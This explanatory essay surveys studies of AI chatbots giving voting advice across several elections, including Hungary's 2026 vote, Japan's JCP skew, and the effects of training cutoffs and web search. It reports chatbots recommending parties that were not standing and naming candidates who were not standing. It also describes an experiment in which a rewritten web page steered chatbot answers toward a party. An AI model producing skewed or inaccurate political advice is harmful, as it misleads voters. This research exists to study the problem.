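A chatbot needs some information about a voter to place them in the right bloc, and Lauren, the fictional Welsh lorry driver, had given almost none. ChatGPT suggested Labour or Plaid Cymru, while Grok suggested Reform UK, so they disagreed even on which side she belonged to.

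She was one of the voters BBC Wales invented to test chatbots shortly before the Welsh election of 7 May 2026. Robinson's *The New Election Threat* lists six chatbots: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and Grok. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) counts five and reports that all of them gave advice. The chatbots also assigned voters to the wrong constituency and named candidates who were not standing, and Gemini suggested a member of the Welsh parliament who had died in 2025.

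All three parties suggested to Lauren were major parties. Plaid Cymru and Reform UK led the polls, and Labour had headed every Welsh government since 1999. The chatbots may have left out smaller parties because of their size, but size did not determine which major party each chatbot chose. In a separate test that RMIT describes, a researcher at the data analytics firm Signify got advice from two of five chatbots. Grok again recommended Reform UK, while Perplexity chose the Liberal Democrats. Each chatbot may consistently default to a particular party, although two tests are too few to establish that.

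A larger Spanish test also used questions that revealed little about the user's politics. UOC's *Can AI decide how I vote?* describes how Lalueza, Aced and Gil put 61 questions to each of five chatbots in four languages in January 2026, for a total of 1,220 queries. A typical question asked which party to vote for if the user's main concern was housing, a concern that people might share whether they want rent controls or fewer building regulations.

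The chatbots recommended PSOE, the governing Socialists, most often. The conservative People's Party had won more seats at the previous election and appeared in 96.3 percent of answers, but its recommendation score was only 28.2, far behind PSOE's. The chatbots also mentioned the far-right Vox frequently, but gave it fewer than 6 percent of their recommendations. Mentioning a party is evidently a separate step from recommending it, and salience, in the sense of how readily a model produces a party's name, explains only the mentions.

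Sumar and Podemos, both on the left, came next after PSOE but far behind it. The user gave no policy views to match, so the models' own centre-left tendency may have had more influence here than in the Dutch or German test. The choice of concerns could also have favoured left-wing parties, because many articles about housing or health care quote their plans. The other three chatbots refused more than 90 percent of the time, so most of the recommendations came from ChatGPT and Grok, and the Spanish pattern is weak evidence about chatbots in general.

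A party's size still seems to affect some default recommendations. In a Japanese test described by Stanford APARC, three of five models often recommended the Liberal Democratic Party, the country's largest, when the voter gave no policy views. When the voter expressed left-leaning views, all five recommended the much smaller Communist Party, even though other parties held broadly similar positions. A chatbot's default recommendation therefore doesn't reliably predict which party it will recommend once a voter has expressed political views.

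## What models know about each party, and how old that knowledge is

Unless it searches the web, a chatbot can match a voter only to parties whose positions it learned from its training text. Much of what it learned about them dates from earlier elections.

### Why a model remembers some parties better

During training, each sentence about a party changes the model's internal numbers very slightly, and later training on other text can undo the change. The model retains a fact when many differently worded sentences change the numbers in the same direction. Kandpal and colleagues measured this effect with trivia questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023). Accuracy rose steeply with the number of training documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. When they removed some of those documents and trained a model again, it did worse on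 the corresponding questions, which shows that the documents themselves had improved accuracy.

Documents are useful for voting advice when they mention a party together with an issue. An article about a court case against Geert Wilders contains nothing about the PVV's pension policy. A famous party can therefore be poorly documented on many of the 30 statements in a voting advice application.

When a model lacks documents about a party, it can still produce a plausible position from what it has learned about similar parties, for example that a left-wing party probably supports rent control. Such guesses work well for parties that follow the usual pattern but badly for a party like Germany's BSW, which combines left-wing and right-wing positions.

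Wrong guesses hurt a little-known party even if the model has no preference for famous names. Suppose a questionnaire has $n$ statements with only "agree" and "disagree" as answers, a party really agrees with the voter on $m$ of them, and the model gets a share $c$ of the party's positions right. The agreement the model finds is then, on average,

$$E = mc + (n-m)(1-c)$$

Suppose a voter has exactly the same views as a new party on 30 statements, so $m$ is 30, and agrees with an established party on 24. If the model gets 93 percent of both parties' positions right, it finds on average 27.9 agreements with the new party and 22.7 with the established one, and recommends the new party. If it gets only 70 percent of the new party's positions right, and still 93 percent of the established party's, the new party's score drops to 21 and the model recommends the established party. The recommendation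 changes at about 76 percent. Every error about the new party lowers its score because the match is perfect, while errors on the six statements where the voter disagrees with the established party raise that party's score.

### What a training cutoff leaves out

People may use a model for a year or more after its training cutoff. Its training data also contains relatively little about the final months before the cutoff, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens.

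A party founded after the cutoff is missing from the model's training data. When a party splits, older text links the departing politicians' positions to their former party. Sahra Wagenknecht, who founded the BSW, was one of Die Linke's best-known politicians until late 2023, so a model could attribute her strict views on immigration to Die Linke. Mergers also make older text outdated. GroenLinks and the PvdA first ran a joint list for the Dutch parliament in 2023, and most earlier articles describe two parties with separate programmes.

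Parties also change their positions. The German Greens campaigned in 2021 against sending weapons to war zones, then strongly supported arming Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. A model trained on both positions may present the older one as current, especially if it appears in more documents.

A party that suddenly becomes large still takes years to catch up with older parties in the training text. Suppose news sites have published 100 articles a month about Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's party, since shortly before it returned to power in 2010, and 30 a month since 2012 about the Democratic Coalition (DK), a centre-left party founded by a former prime minister. Suppose they have also published 100 a month about Tisza since April 2024, when Péter Magyar announced that he would run as its candidate. These numbers are invented, but the dates are roughly right.

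| Party | Articles a month | Total by the end of 2024 | Total by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidesz | 100 | 18,000 | 19,200 |
| DK | 30 | 4,680 | 5,040 |
| Tisza | 100 | 900 | 2,100 |

By the end of 2025, Tisza had received as much attention as Fidesz for 21 months, and more than three times as much as DK. If a model were trained on all these articles, its training data would still include more than twice as many about DK as about Tisza.

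### Hungary's missing winner

The Hungarian election of 12 April 2026 was close to a natural experiment on this point. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini on 23 and 24 March, using a clean browser session for each question, a Hungarian internet address and Hungarian language settings. Its researchers used a draft of the Hungarian voting advice application Voksmonitor to make five voter profiles, each matching the positions of a different party with a national list. They submitted every profile to each chatbot ten times with a request for advice and ten times with a request for the percentage match with each party. Two researchers independently coded the 200 answers.

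Liberties gave detailed results for the Fidesz and Tisza profiles in its preliminary report of 7 April. The table shows how the chatbots responded when the fictional voter asked whom to vote for.

| Chatbot and profile | Picked out the profile's own party | Mentioned Tisza | Included parties that were not standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Tisza profile | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| ChatGPT, Fidesz profile | 50% | 10% | 90% |
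| Gemini, Tisza profile | 10% | 70% | 100% |
| Gemini, Fidesz profile | 100% | 50% | 90% |

ChatGPT never presented Tisza as the main option for a voter who held exactly Tisza's views. In half of its answers, it named DK as the closest match. It also mentioned Momentum, a liberal party that had decided not to stand.

The final report, published in July, seems to have changed the first figure slightly. GMX's *AI chatbots give 'inaccurate and unreliable' voting advice* reports that ChatGPT failed to recommend Tisza in 90 percent of cases, and Marton's *Ga ChatGPT valgvinnerens politikk* (2026) that it identified the party at most once in ten attempts. With ten answers, the difference between 0 and 10 percent is a single answer, which the researchers may have coded differently the second time.

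Under the July figure, that one answer weakens the evidence that ChatGPT handled Tisza worse than Fidesz in this test. If ChatGPT recognised both profiles equally well, a gap as large as 0 against 5 out of ten would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time, but a gap as large as 1 against 5 would occur about 14 percent of the time. For Gemini the gap is 1 against 10, which would occur by chance about once in 8,000 tries.

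The requests for percentages give further evidence about ChatGPT. They show which parties each chatbot scored at all, whatever score it gave them.

| Party | Scored by ChatGPT | Scored by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Fidesz | 90% | 95% |
| DK | 90% | 100% |
| Mi Hazánk (far right) | 70% | 45% |
| MKKP (satirical) | 5% | 40% |
| Tisza | 0% | 90% |

ChatGPT declined to give percentages in a tenth of its answers. In the rest, it always included Fidesz and DK but never Tisza, and it matched the Tisza profile most closely with DK or Momentum. Gemini gave Momentum a score every time.

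The two chatbots seem to have failed in different ways. ChatGPT rarely named Tisza. Gemini named it in most of its answers and scored it in 90 percent of the percentage lists, but picked it for only one in ten of the matching profiles. Gemini evidently had the party's name but may have lacked information about its positions, which would lower the party's apparent agreement with the voter, as in the calculation above. If Gemini used web search more, that could explain part of the difference.

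Repeating a question often changed the answer. For the same Fidesz profile, ChatGPT put agreement with the MSZP, Hungary's old Socialist party, at 25 to 35 percent one time and 60 to 70 percent another. ChatGPT probably generated these figures without comparing the parties' positions item by item. Missing information is an unlikely cause, because the MSZP governed Hungary until 2010 and must appear in a great deal of text. Gemini sometimes put nearly all the opposition parties at the same distance from the Fidesz profile, despite large differences among those parties.

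Simon adds that the list of parties changed from one run to the next. The errors were still not spread evenly. If ChatGPT had picked at random among the five parties with national lists, it would have named Tisza and DK in about two of ten answers each.

### Current size or old prominence

Tisza was a big party at the time of the 2026 election. In the week of the vote, Arning (2026) wrote in *2026 Hungarian Elections and AI* that recent polls showed it might win. It won 53.2 percent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, according to the Hungarian research institute Political Capital (2026), while Fidesz and its ally KDNP won 38.6 percent and 52 seats. DK had consistently polled below the 5 percent it needed to enter parliament.

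Parties' size a few years earlier explains the chatbots' recommendations much better than their current size does. Tisza received almost no recommendations, although a preference for currently large parties should have given it more than its profile deserved. Many recommendations went instead to a party with little chance of winning a seat. In the parliament elected in 2022, DK was the largest opposition party and Momentum also had seats, so text from those years presents them as the alternatives to Orbán.

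Fidesz was large, long established and heavily covered, so its good results fit either explanation. MKKP helps distinguish between the two. It has competed in national elections since 2018, much longer than Tisza, but ChatGPT scored it in only 5 percent of the lists. A long history was evidently not enough without a lot of coverage.

Chatbots' mentions of parties that were not standing are more direct evidence of outdated knowledge. GMX reports that 96 percent of answers in the final study mentioned at least one party that was not on the national ballot. A preference for large parties, or for the left or right, would not lead a chatbot to discuss a party that no one could vote for. But the figure includes some harmless cases, because Gemini mentioned these parties only in passing when the voter had Fidesz's views.

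DK's past prominence may not be the only reason ChatGPT chose it. Tisza combined positions that usually belong to different camps. Like DK, it wanted close relations with the European Union, but it also wanted to keep the border fence that Orbán had built. A model that sorts voters coarsely could take pro-European answers as signs of an opposition voter, then name the opposition party it associates most strongly with those views. This might have happened even to an older party with Tisza's programme. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give a chatbot Tisza's positions under an invented name, alongside the other parties' positions, and see whether it matched the voter's answers to the renamed party.

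According to GMX, the final report suggests gaps in training data, moderation systems and limited language processing as possible causes. Poor Hungarian cannot be the main problem for Gemini, because it recognised the Fidesz profile every time in Hungarian. A general moderation rule against naming parties would not explain why ChatGPT named DK so often.

Rónay (2026), in *Orbán Viktor felé terelte a magyarokat a mesterséges intelligencia*, argues that the models' advice reflected an older political reality, though it could look like a bias towards Orbán. Fifteen years of government communication, press coverage and analysis had accumulated around Fidesz, while Tisza had risen quickly. This is a reasonable inference from the results, but neither Rónay nor the Hungarian researchers measured how often either party appears in the chatbots' training text.

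Past prominence also does not explain some results from other countries. In the Dutch test, chatbots neglected the VVD even though it has long been prominent. In the Danish test, they treated the Moderates and the Denmark Democrats differently even though the two parties are equally new.

### How well models know the positions

*GermanPartiesQA* (2025), by Jan Batzner and colleagues, covers knowledge of party positions only indirectly. It mainly compares the models' own answers to Wahl-O-Mat statements with the parties' answers. It also tests how the models' answers change when the prompt says the user is a particular politician, or tells the model to answer as that politician. Answering as a politician requires some idea of where the politician's party stands. *Polistemics* (2026), by Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, cites this paper and an earlier European study for the conclusion that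 models have substantial knowledge of politics, but that this knowledge varies between models and parties.

In *MÖVE*, a German benchmark for public authorities, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) evaluated 39 models for Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned company that prints Germany's passports. They count knowledge of party positions among the conditions for responsible use, along with a low rate of invented facts and modest energy consumption. The best model differed from task to task, and size alone was a poor predictor of quality. An authority therefore cannot assume that the largest model, or the one that writes the best summaries, is also the most accurate on party positions.

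Peters and colleagues go further into what models do when their information is incomplete. They took the reasons that parties had given for their positions in the 2025 editions of Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer, covering seven German and eight Dutch parties. Another model rewrote each one as a paragraph of four to six sentences that opens with the party's position. This produced 485 pairs of a party and a statement. The researchers then asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash what each party's position was, and supplied the paragraph in different forms:

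- In the baseline test, the model received the clear paragraph.
- In the "absent" condition, it received nothing.
- The "vague" version discussed the same issue but left the party's position open.
- The "contradictory" version added a passage with the opposite position, taken from the ideologically closest party that held it.

One further condition buried the paragraph among irrelevant passages, and another replaced it with a distant opponent's position. Three other models scored the answers on whether they reported the evidence correctly, avoided taking sides and expressed the right amount of certainty.

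The average score was 97 percent with clear evidence about German parties. It fell to 86 percent with no evidence, 85 percent with vague evidence and 80 percent with contradictory evidence. Irrelevant passages and false positions hardly changed the score.

When the supplied paragraph falsely gave a party its opponent's views, the models' answers usually followed the paragraph rather than their training. Clear, current information in the prompt can therefore override older training data, at least when the instructions tell the model to use it. Under the same conditions, a chatbot given Tisza's programme could probably have described it correctly. It might still have failed to match the programme to the voter, a task that none of these questions tested.

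### Answers from memory

The condition without evidence is closest to asking a chatbot that does not search. The models were instructed to say so if they could not find the answer, and GPT-5.4 did this every time. Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged that the information was missing but often answered from memory anyway. Those answers matched the party's actual position 93 percent of the time for Claude and 79 percent for Qwen.

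Those rates would be high enough for many recommendations. In the calculation with 30 statements, a model that got 79 percent of the new party's positions right would still, on average, narrowly pick it over an established party whose positions it got right as often as Claude did for these parties. But the rates cover only the questions the models answered, and they may have left more questions unanswered where their information was poorest.

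The timing also helped, because Peters and colleagues ran the test in May and June 2026, after both elections, and think the two models' knowledge probably reaches close to the election dates. Voters need the information before an election, when the newest programmes are least likely to be in the training text. According to the same paper, earlier tests of chatbots that look up party documents found that their answers disagreed with official positions in 25 to 54 percent of cases, so errors large enough to reverse a match do occur in tools that voters can use.

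When given no evidence, Qwen scored 28 points lower on Die Linke than on the other German parties because it answered from memory more often. A low score here is a sign of confidence and does not mean that the model had less information about the party. The pattern was similar for the Dutch Socialist Party and the PVV. The models relied on memory least for the BSW, as one would expect of a party founded in 2024.

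Die Linke's sharply defined programme may help explain why Qwen was so ready to answer for it, even though the CDU/CSU and the SPD have governed Germany for decades and presumably appear in more of the model's training text. The Socialist Party and the PVV also have sharply defined programmes, and a model can guess many of these three parties' positions without having memorised a specific document. An easily guessed programme would also help a party in voting advice, because the model could match more of the voter's views to it. This fits the PVV's success in the Dutch test, though the Socialist Party came first there much less often.

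When models were given contradictory passages about the BSW or the Dutch farmers' party BBB, both new parties, they typically blended the two into one position. Peters and colleagues suggest that a model with little prior information about a party may fail to detect the conflict. For German parties, but not Dutch ones, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often used the first passage and disregarded the second. The first passage tended to contain the party's real position, so the models may have favored the position that matched their training data, or whichever passage came first.

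The BSW figures are based on only 17 statements, because the party gave no reasons for its other 21 answers. Its 21-point advantage on the check for answering from memory therefore amounts to fewer than four statements.

### What changed when the names were hidden

Peters and colleagues tested whether the party's name affected the models' answers by replacing it with a label such as "Party A" and running the clear and vague versions again. If a model had relied only on the paragraph, its answers should have stayed the same.

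When the evidence was clear, most scores barely changed. The main exception was tone. All three models softened some parties' language more than others', especially the AfD's and Die Linke's. Hiding the party names reduced this softening in GPT-5.4, most for the AfD and least for the SPD, so the model had apparently softened the AfD's words partly because they came from the AfD. Answering in English instead of German also narrowed the gaps between parties.

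This measure of tone is the least reliable part of the benchmark, as the three models' scores differed more on it than on any other aspect of impartiality. The rewriting had also more than doubled the frequency of words like "absolutely" and "massive" in the German paragraphs, so a model that removed them might have brought the text closer to the party's original wording. But the differences between parties persisted among paragraphs that the rewriting had lengthened by similar amounts.

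When the evidence was vague, hiding party names slightly improved the accuracy and caution of answers about most parties. This suggests that a familiar name leads models to fill gaps with what they expect the party to think. However, GPT-5.4 and Qwen did clearly worse on the BSW when its name was hidden.

The BSW result fits poorly with the idea that weak prior knowledge stops a model from noticing poor evidence. A model has no prior knowledge of "Party A" whichever party the label replaces, so on that theory the scores for the CDU/CSU or the SPD should have dropped as well, but most parties' scores rose. With 17 statements, the drop for the BSW could be due to chance. The researchers also did not hide the names in the contradictory condition, where the blending of positions was most common, so the cause of the blending is still unknown.

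Peters and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the influence of prior knowledge from the models' behaviour rather than measuring it directly. The name test shows that a party's name can change an answer when the evidence stays the same. This may not be due to how often the name appeared in training, because names also carry associations, such as the AfD's reputation for extreme language.

### Counting mentions in the training text

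OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the text used to train ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so outsiders cannot count how often it mentions each party. They can estimate this from substitutes such as the number of news articles about a party, but developers filter and repeat their sources, which could change the proportions considerably. A few models, including OLMo from the research institute Ai2, come with their full training text. Researchers could count the documents that mention each party together with each issue, then ask the model for the party's positions and for voting advice. If frequency matters, the model should make more errors about the positions of rarely mentioned parties and recommend those parties less often than their positions warrant.

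A count would not rule out that some other property of famous parties, such as a simple programme, produces the recommendations. An experiment with an invented party would avoid this problem. Researchers could write a programme for the party, further train one copy of a model on 100 articles about it and another copy on 10,000, and give both the same voter profiles. They would also need to ask each copy to state the party's positions. If both copies stated the positions equally well but the one trained on 10,000 articles recommended the party to more voters, the extra recommendations would come from the familiarity of the name. If the copy trained on 100 articles got the positions wrong, and supplying the programme in the prompt removed the difference in recommendations, the cause would be missing knowledge.

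## How web search changes which party is recommended

Web search can fill gaps in what a model learned from its training text, which gives a new party a better chance of being recommended over an old one. But the advice then also depends on which pages the search engine ranks highly and which of them the chatbot can read.

### From the question to the recommendation

Suppose a Japanese voter tells a chatbot that she opposes changing the constitution and asks which party to choose. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chatbot uses web search to answer a question. First, the model turns her question into several search queries, such as "parties against constitutional amendment". A search engine returns a ranked list of pages for each query, and the program takes the top few and summarises the parts relevant to her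 question. The model then writes an answer from the summaries, with links to some of the pages.

Web search can exclude a party before the model compares any positions. If the party has published one page about the constitution and a rival has published hundreds of articles, the rival is more likely to appear near the top of the results. The chatbot may also be unable to read a page. Many websites have a robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) should not collect. According to the Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association's *Statement on Protecting News Content in Generative AI* (2025), its members' major news sites use this file to refuse AI companies. Compliance is voluntary, however, and the association still found members' articles among chatbots' references. A paywall is a stronger barrier, but a search engine may still supply the headline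 and opening lines, so a link to an article doesn't prove that the model had the full text.

### Eleven parties and one policy view

Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, tested models with web search in the week before Japan's lower house election of 8 February 2026. They used 36,300 invented voter profiles. The profiles combined two genders, 11 regions, an urban or rural home, and 25 policy conditions. In 24 conditions, the voter took one of two opposing views on one of 12 issues, and in the remaining condition the voter gave no view. Each prompt, written in Japanese, listed 11 parties, told the model to search the web for the latest news, and asked it to name one party.

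The five models were GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast. The Grok versions are the same model with different search settings. One searched only the web, and the other also searched posts on the social network X.

When the voter gave no policy view, GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok most often named the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), in 41 to 50 percent of their answers. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini refused more than half the time and named the LDP in only about 5 percent. No model named the Japanese Communist Party in more than 7 percent of its answers. All the models named Team Mirai, founded in 2025, less often than its election result would suggest, so access to current pages did not remove the disadvantage of being new.

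Stating a single left-leaning view usually made the chatbots recommend the JCP much more often. The table shows the increase in the JCP's share of recommendations, in percentage points, compared with stating no view. The second column gives the number of parties that told the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun they at least partly shared the view.

| Voter's view | Parties sharing it | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini | Grok without X | Grok with X |
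|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the constitution unchanged | JCP and 2 others | 54 | 66 | 37 | 97 | 98 |
| Ban corporate donations | JCP and 7 others | 34 | 85 | 88 | 98 | 100 |
| Phase out nuclear power | JCP and 4 others | 75 | 28 | 32 | 91 | 67 |
| Allow separate surnames in marriage | JCP and 5 others | 9 | 48 | 44 | 28 | 46 |
| Cooperate with China | 4 others, not the JCP | 1 | 60 | 42 | 0 | 1 |
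| Accept more foreign workers | JCP and 2 others | 1 | −7 | 6 | −1 | 0 |

The JCP gained with every model on nine of the twelve issues. The exceptions were China, foreign workers and the consumption tax. GPT-5 Mini recommended the LDP to about three quarters of the voters who wanted more foreign workers, perhaps because employers want them too. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini recommended the JCP to voters who wanted closer relations with China, although the party had told the Yomiuri that it neither agreed nor disagreed with that position. The models may have relied on the word "Communist" in the party's name.

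Most individual recommendations of the JCP were defensible, since the party opposes constitutional amendment. But so do Reiwa Shinsengumi, a left-wing populist party, and the small Social Democratic Party (SDP). An even split would have given each party a third of the opponents of amendment, whereas Grok gave the JCP 98 or 99 percent of them.

Each prompt contained only one issue, so the model had to choose among parties that fitted equally well. A longer list of views might not have helped much, because the JCP and the SDP gave the same answer to nine of the Yomiuri's ten questions, and the JCP and Reiwa agreed on eight of the nine that Reiwa answered. When parties are this similar, a small advantage can decide almost every recommendation.

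Size does not explain why the JCP had the advantage. Hall's *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026) reports that Reiwa won nine seats to the JCP's eight in the 2024 election, and that the JCP now holds about 0.9 percent of lower house seats.

The prompts also required the model to pick a party, so the answers show which party it would name but not how often chatbots recommend one to real users. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT questions from their own accounts. Only 2 of its 576 answers to requests for voting advice included an outright recommendation.

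### The explanation from open websites

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the JCP's success to which pages the models can read. The party publishes a newspaper, Shimbun Akahata ("Red Flag"), on a free website, while the major commercial newspapers try to block AI crawlers. The JCP's website was the second most cited site for GPT-5 Mini and the web-only Grok, and the third most cited for the Grok that also searched X. Akahata looks like an ordinary newspaper, so a model might also treat the party's campaign material as independent reporting.

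However, the chatbots still often linked to the commercial press. *VoteGEO-Bench* (Zhang and Xiao, 2026) sorted the links from the same experiment, leaving out Gemini because it hardly ever gave any. Depending on the model, 46 to 61 percent of the links went to news organisations and 25 to 44 percent to sites that parties, candidates and other organisations publish themselves.

The differences between models are also evidence against the idea that newspaper articles keep models from favouring the JCP. National newspapers were the most common type of source in 48 percent of the web-only Grok's answers, while party websites were the most common in 42 percent of GPT-5 Mini's. Yet opposition to constitutional amendment raised Grok's JCP recommendations by 97 points, compared with 66 for GPT-5 Mini. Grok may have had access to only the opening lines of many newspaper articles, which would weaken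 this objection but not remove it.

Gemini's sources are unknown, but it probably had access to newspapers through Google. Japanese newspaper publishers complain that they cannot opt out of Google's AI search and still appear in its ordinary search results (Asia News Network, *Japanese newspaper group demands government build system for blocking AI searches*, 2026). Miyazaki and Hall write that the restrictions would cut models off from newspapers if companies broadly obeyed them.

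Chatbots can evidently read other parties' websites too, not just the JCP's, when a question names the party. In a Japanese-language follow-up, *生成エンジンにおける引用脆弱性の解明* (2026), Mochizuki and colleagues asked chatbots about the policies of nine named parties. For three opposition parties, including Nippon Ishin (Innovation), 70 to 90 percent of the links led to the party's own site, compared with 21 to 48 percent for the LDP.

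Akahata, the JCP's daily newspaper, may help the party mainly because it publishes so much. The voter in Miyazaki and Hall's test named an issue instead of a party, and a daily newspaper has many articles on almost any issue. This could explain why the JCP appeared in search results more often than Reiwa or the SDP. Nobody has counted the three parties' pages on each issue or recorded where those pages ranked.

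Miyazaki and Hall tested whether models mistake party pages for journalism by asking four models to label each of 30 web pages as news or public relations 100 times. In their chart, GPT-4o Mini accounts for about three quarters of the errors on party pages. The other three models each labelled any given party page as news in at most 36 of 100 trials. But GPT-4o Mini usually moved fewer voters to the JCP than the others did, so mistaking party pages for news cannot be the main cause of the shift to the JCP. A model might still give a party article too much weight even if it correctly identifies the publisher.

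The links a model cites don't show whether those pages led to its recommendation. A model may read Akahata and then choose the JCP, or it may choose the JCP first and then look for pages that support it. Zhang and Xiao also found that only 3 to 9 percent of the pages cited on an issue appeared on every day they sampled, while the effects of the policy views on recommendations stayed broadly stable through the week. A single article is therefore unlikely to have determined the advice, although the same websites reappeared more often than the same pages.

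### With search switched off

Miyazaki and Hall tested four of the original models (Grok only in its web version) with search off on 11 March 2026, using 1,100 profiles, to check whether the JCP recommendations depended on live search. Left-leaning views still raised JCP recommendations in all four models. The effect was as large as before the election, or slightly larger, in GPT-4o Mini and Grok. It was much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so search probably contributes in those two.

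The tests covered four of the most capable models available on 17 March. The table shows the average rise in JCP recommendations, in percentage points, across all 12 left-leaning views for the three models that answered both with search on and with search off. The fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also favoured the JCP with search on, but it refused almost every request with search off.

| Model | Search on | Search off |
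|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 60 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 42 |

Search made almost no difference on average. Each run had only 48 left-leaning profiles, so chance could hide a difference of up to about 20 points in any one model, but not one large enough to explain most of the effect. Both tests took place after the election, when a search could also return the election result. This complicates the comparison with February, but it doesn't change the finding that the preference for the JCP persists without search.

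This result fits badly with the paper's abstract, which attributes the convergence on the JCP to the information environment. The supplement concludes nearly the opposite, that the pattern seems to be a structural feature of the models rather than a response to web search.

The explanation could still be right in a revised form. Akahata's articles may have entered the models' training text, in which case the JCP would benefit from its open website even when the models don't search the web. Recent blocking of AI crawlers would explain little of this advantage in GPT-4o Mini, because that model's training data ends in October 2023, only two months after OpenAI told publishers how to block its training crawler. Older paywalls could also have kept other publishers' articles out of the training text.

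A model can place parties roughly on the political spectrum without a special website. The JCP is over a century old, has an unmistakable name, and is probably the first party writers mention when discussing the Japanese far left. It therefore marks the left end of the spectrum, even though the SDP's answers to the Yomiuri put the SDP slightly further left. A model that connects opposition to constitutional amendment with the far left would then name the JCP from memory.

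The results for right-leaning voters support this account. When a voter supported amending the constitution, the LDP received between 70 and 100 percent of recommendations, even though five other parties also supported amendment at least partly. Akahata's influence cannot explain this result. The LDP is the largest party and has campaigned for amendment for decades, so a model could easily pick it to represent that side.

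The order of the parties in the prompt may also have favored the JCP, with search on or off. The JCP was always listed fifth, Reiwa sixth and the SDP ninth, so a model that took the first good match would choose the JCP over the other two. But order cannot explain the answers on corporate donations, because two parties that wanted a ban were listed earlier and the JCP still got most of the recommendations from four of the five models. Shuffling the list would show whether order has a smaller effect.

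A more direct test of Akahata's influence would be to leave search on and remove only the JCP's website from the results. If the JCP's share then fell, the site would be a cause. Switching off search removes every party's pages, so it cannot isolate the effect of one site.

### Where search does change the advice

Comparing the two versions of Grok shows the effect of search more clearly, because both use the same underlying model. Adding access to X lowered the LDP's share of all recommendations by 1.4 points and the JCP's by 1.0. Reiwa gained 1.9 points, Team Mirai 0.7 and the SDP 0.6. Miyazaki and Hall describe this as a modest shift to the left, contrary to the American expectation that content on X favours the right. Recommendations also became slightly less concentrated, since the two parties that Grok recommended most both lost share.

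Although these totals are small, the changes on particular issues are large. The next table shows the approximate share of JCP recommendations for the two versions, calculated from the regression results.

| Voter's view | Web only | Web and X |
|---|---|---|
| Phase out nuclear power | 92% | 67% |
| Keep the number of seats in parliament | 84% | 62% |
| Spend less on defence | 76% | 87% |
| Allow separate surnames in marriage | 30% | 46% |

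Each figure is based on about 300 answers, so differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The sources available to a model can therefore change which party it recommends, sometimes in a quarter of cases. But extra sources helped the JCP on some issues and hurt it on others, so the effects mostly cancelled out overall. Adding X also meant changing the prompt's search instruction, but only to name X as a second place to look.

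Search also seems to affect a model's default recommendations, the ones it makes when voters give no view. In the March test with search on, GPT-5 Mini's JCP share was 25 points lower for voters with right-leaning views than for those who gave no view. A share cannot fall below zero, so the model must have recommended the JCP to at least about a quarter of voters who gave no view, up from 7 percent in February. With search off, this difference was close to zero. The March figure comes from only 44 profiles without a view, but it suggests that a model's default can change within weeks when the web pages it finds change.

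An experiment by Zhang and Xiao shows more directly that the content of pages matters. With live search off, they gave models fixed sets of pages based on the links from the Japanese test, then had another model rewrite one page to favour a party mentioned on that page. The sets for the Japanese election averaged 63 pages. Organising the rewritten page better raised the share of answers mentioning the party by about 4 points, both for the largest parties (from 72 percent) and for the smallest (from 29 percent). The share of answers that gave the party more words than any other rose by only 1 to 1.5 points.

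These are gains in exposure, and a chatbot can mention a party without recommending it, as happened with the People's Party in the Spanish test. The experiment also skipped the search stage, where a rewritten page would first have to outrank competing pages. Still, the gain came from rewriting one page among dozens, and a party can rewrite its whole website. Hall expects parties to start writing pages for chatbots much as they already do for search engines. Parties that chatbots now rarely mention have the most to gain, since 4 extra points matter much more to a party that starts at 29 percent than to one at 72 percent.

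## Who asks for the advice and what it does to their vote

Chatbots that recommend the wrong party affect an election only if enough voters ask for advice and follow it. Surveys give a rough idea of how many might ask, but there is far less evidence on how many follow the advice.

### Intending to ask, asking, and getting a recommendation

The Dutch figure of one in ten comes from a survey of intentions. Before the October 2025 election, researchers asked 1,220 people how likely they were to ask ChatGPT or another chatbot for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. According to AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI for election advice* (2025), 10 percent thought it likely, 13 percent were undecided and 77 percent thought it unlikely. Among people under 35, 17 percent thought it likely, compared with 6 percent of those aged 55 and over. The question did not distinguish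 between voters who wanted a chatbot to name a party and those who wanted information about the parties' plans, such as their housing policies.

AlgoSoc extrapolates from this to 1.8 million people, but that is a tenth of the Dutch population, including children, while a tenth of the electorate is about 1.3 million. The real number could be higher if people are embarrassed to admit they would ask a chatbot, or lower because many people never do what they say in surveys they are likely to do.

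Peters and colleagues cite a finding by Luettgau and others that up to 13 percent of eligible voters in Britain used conversational AI during the 2024 general election. They use it as evidence that people consult chatbots for political information, but it doesn't show how many asked for a voting recommendation. The estimate is also more than two years old, and use has grown quickly since. In the United States, about four in ten adults now say they use chatbots to search for information, according to States United's *AI and Elections*. That figure covers searches on any subject, though they increasingly include elections.

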